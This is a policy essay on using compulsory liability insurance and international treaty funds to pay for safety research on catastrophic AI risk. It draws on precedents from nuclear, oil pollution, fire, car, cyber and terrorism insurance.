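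Fire insurance shows the basic mechanism. A homeowner who builds in brick also protects the neighbours but bears the whole cost. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) points out that an insurer covering most of the street gets most of the benefit. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurer owned by its customers. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) reports that the company encouraged brick construction and improved firefighters' equipment.

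### One insurer or several

Competing insurers can free ride on one another's research just as developers can. If a $30 million project would cut expected claims from each of five developers by $10 million, an insurer covering only one of them would not pay for it alone, but an insurer covering all five would save $50 million.

Price competition makes the problem worse. The insurer that paid for the project would have to recover its $30 million, while a rival could read the results and offer the same developers cheaper cover. Developers might also drop their insurance once they were safer. They could neither switch insurers nor drop their cover if it were compulsory and only one insurer sold it.

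Trout cites Gebhard Kirchgässner's study of Swiss housing insurance as evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. The Swiss monopolies are public bodies that cover fairly common accidents, so the result may not apply to a private insurer of rare catastrophes.

Competing insurers can also pay for research together. American car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, nearly a decade before the federal government acted on car safety. The institute rated how well cars protect people in crashes, and insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags. Deaths per mile driven fell by 90% over the twentieth century, though many other changes contributed. Property insurers had founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire hazards.

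A shared institute might therefore do much of what Trout wants from a single insurer, but the insurers first have to agree to pay for it. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers in new markets tend to guard their data, hoping to price better than their rivals.

### Trout's mandate

Trout's 2025 design would create a single insurer indirectly, through a law with these conditions:

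1. It applies only to the few developers at the frontier.
2. It covers named catastrophic risks, including some that insurers normally exclude, such as the failure of critical infrastructure and harm from biological weapons.
3. Each developer must carry about $2 billion of cover or more.
4. A developer cannot use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.
5. The insurer must have a strong financial rating, such as an A from the rating agency AM Best.

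The ban on captives matters because Alphabet and Microsoft already have them. A captive would have little independence from its parent and no reason to fund research that helped rivals. Trout also warns against requiring many companies to carry about $100 million in coverage each. Insurers would charge low prices to gain market share and wait for losses to learn where the risks were.

Trout expects, based on conversations with insurers, that a few of them will sell cover of up to a few hundred million dollars for 6% to 10% of the policy limit, the most the policy pays out. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. At the price Trout expects, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million. Trout expects the ordinary market to fail for cover much above $500 million, although the largest companies can assemble up to about $20 billion of cover for more familiar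 risks.

The developers would therefore need a new insurer. Trout's first choice is a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures, which would return any surplus to them. If the developers failed to form one, the government could make insurance companies create a joint underwriting association, a pool that covers a risk the ordinary market refuses. Compared with a mutual, the pool would charge higher premiums, and Trout expects it to spend less on preventing losses. The threat of such a pool is meant to push developers towards the mutual.

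At a premium rate of 6% to 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year. Five developers would together pay $600 million to $1 billion a year. One full claim would use up two to three years of these premiums, so the insurer would have to keep much of the money in reserve, at least at first.

Trout expects the insurer to support research on controlling untrustworthy AI agents, tests for dangerous capabilities and perhaps interpretability. The insurer would have little reason to fund new ways of building AI unrelated to its customers' existing products, so those ideas would still need grants.

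Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would probably benefit from a larger market for AI insurance. The developers would own the mutual that inspected them, a weakness in the design that the word "independent" can obscure. No single developer would control the mutual's board, and each would have a stake in the others' safety because they would share the losses. But with five members, three that found a safety rule expensive could vote to relax it.

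#### How the policy limit affects research

An insurer pays no more than the policy limit on a claim. The table shows how much an insurer with a $2 billion limit and the public would each gain from research that halves the chance of an accident.

| Cost of the accident | Chance before the research | Insurer's expected saving | Public's expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 1% | $10 million | $10 million |
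| $20 billion | 0.5% | $5 million | $50 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | $1 million | $500 million |

The insurer's incentive is right for the smallest accident but shrinks to almost nothing for the largest. The insurer may spend somewhat more than one would expect from these figures, since a $2 billion claim could threaten its survival. Trout also argues that work on insurable catastrophes should reduce the risk of larger ones where the causes are similar. Where the causes differ, the insurer has little reason to act, and the state's indemnity fee would have to provide the incentive.

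### What nuclear insurance shows

The closest precedent is American nuclear power. Electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and this helped bring about the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The system now has three layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | About $500 million |
| Second | All nuclear operators together, after an accident | About $13 billion |
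| Third | The government | Losses above the first two layers |

Private premiums depend partly on how well a plant is run, unlike the government's flat indemnity fees. The private insurers formed a joint underwriting association, American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on the compulsory liability cover. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge when it finds problems. Its ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with the industry's own safety index.

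The insurers also seem to have judged the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study found that their premiums implied one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a 1975 government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. For 100 reactors, the premiums implied an accident every four years and the report implied one every 200 years. A 1992 study of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. However, insurers usually charge extra for uncertainty, so the premiums may have overstated the risk they believed they were taking.

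These inspections did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Afterwards, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, conducts research and shares good practice. They also set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Operators must belong to the institute to buy cover from this insurer, and the institute's inspections affect their premiums.

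The institute once got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by passing its warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator. Serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. But the regulator can revoke a plant's licence, and according to the studies Trout cites, the threat of regulation helps keep the industry's own system working. The record is therefore much stronger evidence for insurance alongside a strong regulator than for insurance alone.

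A post on Oxford Law Blogs suggests that shared liability might lead AI developers to form a mutual on their own, as many large American law firms have. Nuclear operators didn't form one until the accident, even though the shared second layer, which Congress had added four years earlier in 1975, already required them to help pay for one another's losses. Trout suggests they waited because they owed nothing until a disaster happened. Upfront premiums would make the cost visible earlier.

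The nuclear case also shows how reluctant insurers are to take on more of a catastrophic risk. After inflation, American Nuclear Insurers offers little more cover than the industry had in 1957.

### Fuel tanks, cars and cyberattacks

Some evidence from pollution insurance suggests that insurers make more effort when a single claim is expensive. Trout cites studies, including work by Haitao Yin and colleagues on underground fuel tanks, that link insurance against severe leaks to greater care. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution had a weak effect or made companies less careful. However, tank leaks are far smaller and more common than the AI disasters Trout has in mind.

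Car insurance can make drivers less careful. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence of this in data on traffic deaths. Monitoring seems to help. In another study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for possible discounts were safer than average to begin with and then became 30% safer. An AI insurer would need similar access to a developer's internal operations.

Cyber insurance has been profitable but has done less for safety. Insurers kept claims to 32% of premiums in 2017, even though the NotPetya attack that year cost them about $3 billion, partly by excluding the worst scenarios from coverage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security.

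Terrorism insurance failed more abruptly. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded the risk or raised prices sharply. The price of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Construction projects and airlines that needed insurance stopped until the government intervened.

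Trout concludes that insurers price risks reasonably well once they recognise them. The COVID-19 pandemic fits this pattern. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and coped, while many business interruption insurers had not and lost heavily. Catastrophic AI risk is now recognised, but insurers may not know which disasters to plan for. Trout recommends that they regularly model specific scenarios, as the US government already requires for terrorism.

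### Whether insurers can price AI risk

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in 2025 that insurers are unlikely to price AI insurance in ways that make developers safer. They based this largely on cyber insurance, where insurers struggle to judge each customer's security and rely on cruder measures such as size and industry. AI changes even faster, and developers know far more about their models than any insurer does. Schwarcz and Wolff also found that some cyber insurers hired lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings after an attack, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduced what the insurers paid but left others unable to learn from the attack.

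Trout agrees that pricing each developer's risk will be hard but adds that a government agency would face the same difficulty. Insurers can test AI systems by attacking them, which is much cheaper than testing a nuclear plant to destruction. They can also refuse cover to a developer that lacks particular safeguards, much as cyber insurers now require a second form of identification at login. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members to narrow the gap between its knowledge and theirs.

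Even a premium based only on how widely a developer deploys its models would make rapid expansion more expensive. But like a state fee based only on compute, it would not reward precautions.

An insurer's incentive to fund research depends less on accurate pricing, because it pays the claims whether or not its premiums were right and so still gains from discoveries that prevent accidents. But these discoveries help only if developers use them. An insurer that cannot reward developers with lower premiums has to make the new safeguard a condition of cover and check that they comply.

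Trout largely accepts the criticism that lawyers conceal what went wrong, and looks to legislation for a remedy. Laws that require companies to disclose incidents leave less to hide, and clearer rules about who is liable reduce disputes.

### Negligence, lobbying and public regulation

Liability insurance can make a developer pay for harm only if the law makes the developer liable for it. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that a company that expects no liability has nothing to insure. Compulsory insurance would then have little effect, though it would also cost little.

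The type of liability also affects whether insurers have reason to fund research. Suppose developers normally use a test that catches 60% of dangerous faults, and an insurer could develop one that catches 90%. Under negligence rules, a developer that follows normal practice will often owe nothing when the old test misses a fault. Once the better test becomes normal practice, any developer that skips it may be liable. A single insurer could therefore keep claims down by never developing the better test, whereas competing insurers have less control over what counts as normal. Under strict liability, the developer owes damages whether or not it followed normal practice, so the better test saves the insurer money. For this reason, Trout recommends strict liability alongside the mandate.

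An insurer could also lobby for laws that limit its customers' liability. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side and that courts often award more when a defendant is insured. A study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little influence from insurers. These points are less reassuring for a mutual, because the few developers who owned it would also benefit from any law it secured.

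Private inspection might also discourage governments from building expertise. Trout considers this a serious concern but argues that private rules can lead to public ones, as insurers' support for airbags did. This works only if the government keeps enough expertise to judge which private rules should become law. It would also need that expertise to set the indemnity fee for losses beyond the insurer's limit.

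### The market and the law in 2026

So far, insurers have mostly moved away from covering AI risks. Since January 2026, standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms for American insurers, has let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers including WR Berkley and Cincinnati Financial have filed their own exclusions. Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved over 80% of such forms.

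Despite these exclusions, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was still in policies that did not mention AI, so insurers had neither priced nor measured it. According to CSIS, insurers are retreating from AI coverage mainly because they cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist.

A few specialist insurers now sell policies for AI with limits of up to $50 million, which is 2.5% of the cover that Trout's mandate would require from each developer. These policies cover problems such as invented facts, leaked data and copyright claims, which are much smaller harms than those the mandate is meant to cover. OpenAI and Anthropic have been unable to buy enough insurance even for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already face.

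Legislators have shown more interest in independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state licenses to check developers' safety. In spring 2026, Connecticut passed a law creating a multi-year pilot with up to five of these organisations. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it from liability. In July, US House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. An argument for the bill in Fortune (2026) compares developers to aircraft makers, which do not decide alone whether a plane is ready to fly. A California bill that would have shielded certified developers from liability failed.

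Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, so a lenient verifier could win more business. He proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that overlooks a danger may have to pay for the damage. This argument is weaker for the largest disasters, since the insurer pays only up to the policy limit, but a verifier would normally pay nothing. Weil's mandate and Trout's were still proposals in 2026, while the bills and laws that Weil reviews rely on verifiers.

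No insurer appears to fund research on catastrophic AI risk yet. A July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues surveys work on the safety of AI agents and lists developers, universities, government institutes and research groups such as METR and Apollo Research, but no insurers. Trout and colleagues, some of whom work for the insurers QBE and Generali, urge the industry to set up a research body like the one for road safety. A natural first subject would be failures that spread through large numbers of AI agents, since these could produce claims from many customers at once. The report estimates that at most fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time.

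## Collecting premiums across borders

A government can make a developer buy insurance or pay an indemnity fee only if the developer is under its jurisdiction. Trout proposes compulsory insurance but does not discuss how to collect premiums from developers abroad. An AI catastrophe could harm people in every country, and a developer might avoid the premium by training its next model in another country.

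### What pushes a national rate up or down

Suppose a training run carries an expected harm of $1 billion, a quarter of which would fall on the country where the developer is based. A premium that reflected the whole harm would be $1 billion, but a government that counts only the harm to its own residents would charge $250 million.

Suppose the developer could do the same training abroad, where there is no premium, for an extra $50 million. It would move if the premium at home exceeded that. The home country would then lose the premium and the business, while its residents would still face $250 million of expected harm. Its government therefore does best to charge just under $50 million.

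| What the government considers | Effect on the rate | Premium for this run |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to everyone | – | $1 billion |
| Harm to its own residents only | Lowers it | $250 million |
| The developer's option to train abroad | Lowers it further | Just under $50 million |
| Foreign customers who bear part of the premium | Raises it | Still limited by the cost of moving |

The last effect arises when a developer can pass the premium on in its prices. If it passed on all of a $250 million premium and made 80% of its sales abroad, foreign customers would pay $200 million of it, and the home treasury would keep the money. But rivals that paid no premium would limit how far the developer could raise its prices.

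A premium of $50 million is 5% of the expected harm. In the earlier example, the research fund grows with the square of the fee, so a fee at 5% of the correct level would shrink the fund from 36 to 0.09. If governments agreed on a common rate, there would be no reason to move between them, but each would still be tempted to stay out of the agreement, as in other treaties.

Two existing treaty systems collect money for accidents that can cross borders. Both compensate victims, and neither was built to fund research.

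### The oil pollution funds

When a tanker pollutes a member state's coast, the shipowner pays first. The owner is strictly liable, but can usually limit the bill according to the ship's size. The limit for a 25,000-ton tanker is about 17 million special drawing rights (SDRs), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, each worth about £1.02 in December 2025.

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), an intergovernmental body in London, cover losses above the shipowner's liability limit. According to their *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025), the main fund brings the total available for one spill to 203 million SDRs. Members can also join a supplementary fund that raises the total to 750 million SDRs.

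The oil industry provides the money. IOPC Funds (2025) describe the procedure:

1. Each member state reports every company or public body that received more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea that year.
2. The member states decide how much to collect.
3. The fund divides this sum by the total tonnage and bills each receiver directly.
4. For a large spill, it opens a separate account and bills those who received oil in the year before the spill.
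5. After settling all the claims, it returns what is left in that account.

For example, the tanker Marine Honour spilled oil in Singapore in 2024. The latest levy for that spill was £15 million, spread over 1.44 billion tonnes of oil received, so a refinery that had received 10 million tonnes owed about £104,000. After the Erika spill of 1999, contributors paid £118 million and later got back £51.2 million.

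The IOPC Funds have paid £823 million in compensation since 1978, according to their *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The main fund had 123 member states at the end of 2025. The United States was an observer, and China's membership covered only Hong Kong.

Members had paid 98% of the contributions due on the oil they reported, but 30 had not submitted all their reports, and the Dominican Republic's missing reports went back 26 years. If a state's reports or its companies' payments are two years late, the fund delays paying that government's claims after a spill, but not those of fishermen and other private victims. This rule applied to 16 members.

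The levy does little to prevent spills, because a refinery pays the same rate per tonne whether it uses safe tankers or dangerous ones. Any reward for care has to come from the shipowner's liability and insurance.

### The nuclear supplementary fund

The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage dates from 1997 but took effect only in 2015. A member state must ensure that at least 300 million SDRs are available for an accident at one of its reactors. If the damage is greater, all the members contribute to a shared fund. The formula appears in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025):

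contribution = 300 × Cᵢ + 10% × 300 × C × (uᵢ/U)

Cᵢ is the heat output of the country's reactors in megawatts, and C is the total for all members. uᵢ is the country's rate of contribution to the United Nations budget, and U is the sum of the members' rates.

Suppose the members' reactors have a total output of 300,000 megawatts, and one country accounts for 30,000 megawatts of that and a fifth of the members' combined UN rates. That country pays 9 million SDRs for its reactors and 1.8 million for its UN share, toward a fund of 99 million.

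Britain's share of the real fund would be about £6.6 million out of £120 million per accident, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025). Members pay only after an accident, and only as much as the claims require. Half of the fund is normally reserved for victims outside the country where the accident happened.

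Britain became the twelfth member in January 2026, joining Argentina, Benin, Canada, Ghana, India, Japan, Montenegro, Morocco, Romania, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The first eleven had about 43% of the world's operating reactors, according to the IAEA's *Fifth Meeting on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025). China attended that meeting as an observer.

The members are now trying to attract countries that have no reactors. In January 2026 they adopted an amendment that would free all such countries from contributing. It would cost the fund only about £4,000, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026), but every member must ratify it before it takes effect. An AI treaty could similarly exempt countries that have no frontier developers.

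Countries also join for commercial reasons. Poland has awarded the contract for its first nuclear plant to an American consortium, and joining the convention would put Poland and the United States under the same liability rules. This is one reason the European Commission has proposed letting Poland join, according to the European Parliament's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage and its amendment* (2026).

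#### How the United States passes on its share

American law comes closer to a risk-based premium. If an accident abroad obliges the United States to contribute compensation, American nuclear suppliers must provide the money. The US Code's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage contingent cost allocation* (2015) requires the energy secretary to divide the cost among them by a formula that reflects what each company supplied, how much, and how dangerous a failure would be.

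Congress set a deadline of December 2010 for this formula, but the Department of Energy was still only proposing regulations four years later, in *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage Contingent Cost Allocation* (2014). Comparing AI developers would probably be harder, since their models change much faster than reactor parts.

Both treaty systems also raise most of their money after an accident, while safety research needs it beforehand. An AI treaty would have to copy their rules about who pays but collect the money earlier.

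### Charging where models are sold

The oil levy applies where a company receives the oil, regardless of where it was loaded. An AI premium could likewise apply where customers use a model, wherever the developer trained it. Moving the training would then not reduce the premium, because the developer could avoid it only by giving up those customers.

The premium should still depend on risk, and sales should only determine how it is divided between countries. Suppose a developer owes $1 billion and makes 50% of its sales in the United States, 30% in the European Union and 20% elsewhere. If only the EU took part, it would collect $300 million. If the United States joined, the two would collect $800 million.

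A country with no developers of its own might set premiums too high, because foreign companies would pay them and its residents would lose only if prices rose or developers withdrew. A treaty would therefore need a common rate, or at least a maximum.

Sales are also a poor guide to the danger of a model that a developer uses only internally, because such a model could cause a catastrophe without directly earning anything. Members could include the model in the developer's total premium and divide the bill according to sales of the developer's other models.

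### Proof of cover as a condition of access

Under the oil liability convention, a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil needs insurance to use a member country's port, even if the tanker is registered in a non-member country. One member certifies the insurance, and the others accept the certificate. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, so they do not have to pursue an owner abroad.

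An AI treaty could require developers to hold a similar certificate before selling access to a frontier model. Cloud companies and business customers could check the certificate. A developer that had paid its premium in one member country would not have to pay again in another.

The condition works only if the market is worth more than the premium. If the premium were $1 billion, a developer that expected to earn $2 billion in the member countries would pay it, while one that expected to earn $600 million would leave. Members would then lose access to the model but would still be exposed to a catastrophe that began elsewhere. A group of small markets could therefore do little by itself.

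Copying the oil convention word for word would leave a large gap. A shipowner owes nothing if someone else deliberately caused all of the damage. Under the same rule, a developer might owe nothing if a terrorist used its model to build a weapon, and its insurer would have no reason to charge for that risk.

Evasion is also a problem at sea, where the IOPC Funds warn about uninsured ships and a growing "dark fleet". Evasion could be easier with AI, because port officials can inspect a tanker, but customers can reach a foreign model over the internet.

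### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can copy the model and run it. There may be no sale on which to charge a premium, and the developer cannot recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous.

Member countries could make a publisher pay the whole premium before release if it is a known company that sells other products in those countries. This would not work for an anonymous group or a company with no business there.

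The oil funds have dealt with a similar case. In February 2024 the barge Gulfstream capsized off Tobago and spilled an estimated 4,652 tonnes of fuel oil. The barge had no insurance, and investigators had not identified its owner by the end of 2025. The fund nevertheless paid victims about 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (roughly US$6.5 million), using money from oil receivers unconnected to the barge.

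AI developers could pay into a pool for harm from models whose makers can't be made to pay premiums. If the expected harm were $100 million a year, five developers splitting it equally would each owe $20 million. The money could compensate victims or pay for research, but it would give an untraceable publisher no incentive to make its model safer. The paying developers could also fairly object that they were covering the risks of competitors who give their models away.

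Another possibility is to charge the cloud companies that run these models, as the oil funds charge receivers instead of producers. If they sold 10 billion hours of chip time for this purpose, a levy of one cent an hour would raise the $100 million. But people who ran a model on their own computers would pay nothing, and a flat hourly rate would be the same for safe and dangerous models. Nobody appears to have worked out a proposal that solves these problems.

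### What the United States and China would need

The American law on the nuclear treaty shows what the United States wanted in return for joining. The treaty protects American suppliers from potentially unlimited liability for accidents abroad. Congress also made sure taxpayers would not bear the cost, left the existing domestic insurance system in place and ruled out any duty to disclose classified information. In January 2026 the United States joined the consensus to exempt members without reactors from paying.

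An AI treaty on similar terms would limit American developers' liability abroad and let the US government collect their premiums itself. The United States would presumably also insist that Chinese developers pay on the same basis. But in 2026 it had no compulsory AI premium to bring into a treaty.

China's terms are harder to infer, because it has stayed out of the nuclear treaty and kept its mainland out of the oil funds. It might want protection against sanctions. Lloyd's List's *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund* reports that Iran cannot pay its contributions, although the fund has waived the interest and still covers spills there. A Chinese developer under American sanctions could likewise be unable to pay its premium and so lose its certificate. Developers that sell mostly within China would lose little from being excluded abroad, so China would need some other benefit,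 such as a say in how the research money is spent.

The United States and China would both have to accept large bills. The nuclear treaty caps a member's share of the fund at its UN rate plus 8 percentage points, unless the accident happened on its own territory. The United States pays 22% of the UN budget and China about 20%, so their caps would be roughly 30% and 28%. If a formula based on computing power assigned 75% of an AI fund to the United States, the cap would remove 45% of the fund's money. The treaty has no rule for reassigning the excess to other members.

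Each would also need a way to check the other's figures. Nuclear treaty members list their reactors, and other members can object to the list. Reactors are hard to hide, but a training run can take place in a data centre that also does other work.

### Research with military value

The oil convention exempts warships, and the nuclear treaty covers only installations used for peaceful purposes. Governments would probably demand a similar exemption for military AI. But one model can serve both an army and ordinary customers, so a developer might call it military to avoid the premium. Charging for every model that is also sold commercially would limit this.

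Sharing the research is harder than sharing its cost, because some safety advances could also strengthen a rival's military. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might act as a "privileged group", meaning each gains enough from a public good to supply it whatever the others do. The United States and China could then keep most of their premium income for research at home and jointly fund work both were willing to publish, such as a common format for incident reports. This would duplicate some research, and Blomquist and colleagues warn that uncoordinated decisions by great powers could still encourage a race.

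A country might also want its secret research to count towards its contribution. If it owed $1 billion and claimed to have spent $600 million on classified safety work, the other members could not tell whether the money had gone into weapons. They could refuse to count any secret research, or count it only up to a limit. No one appears to have proposed in detail how to set that limit, or how to decide which results are too dangerous to share.
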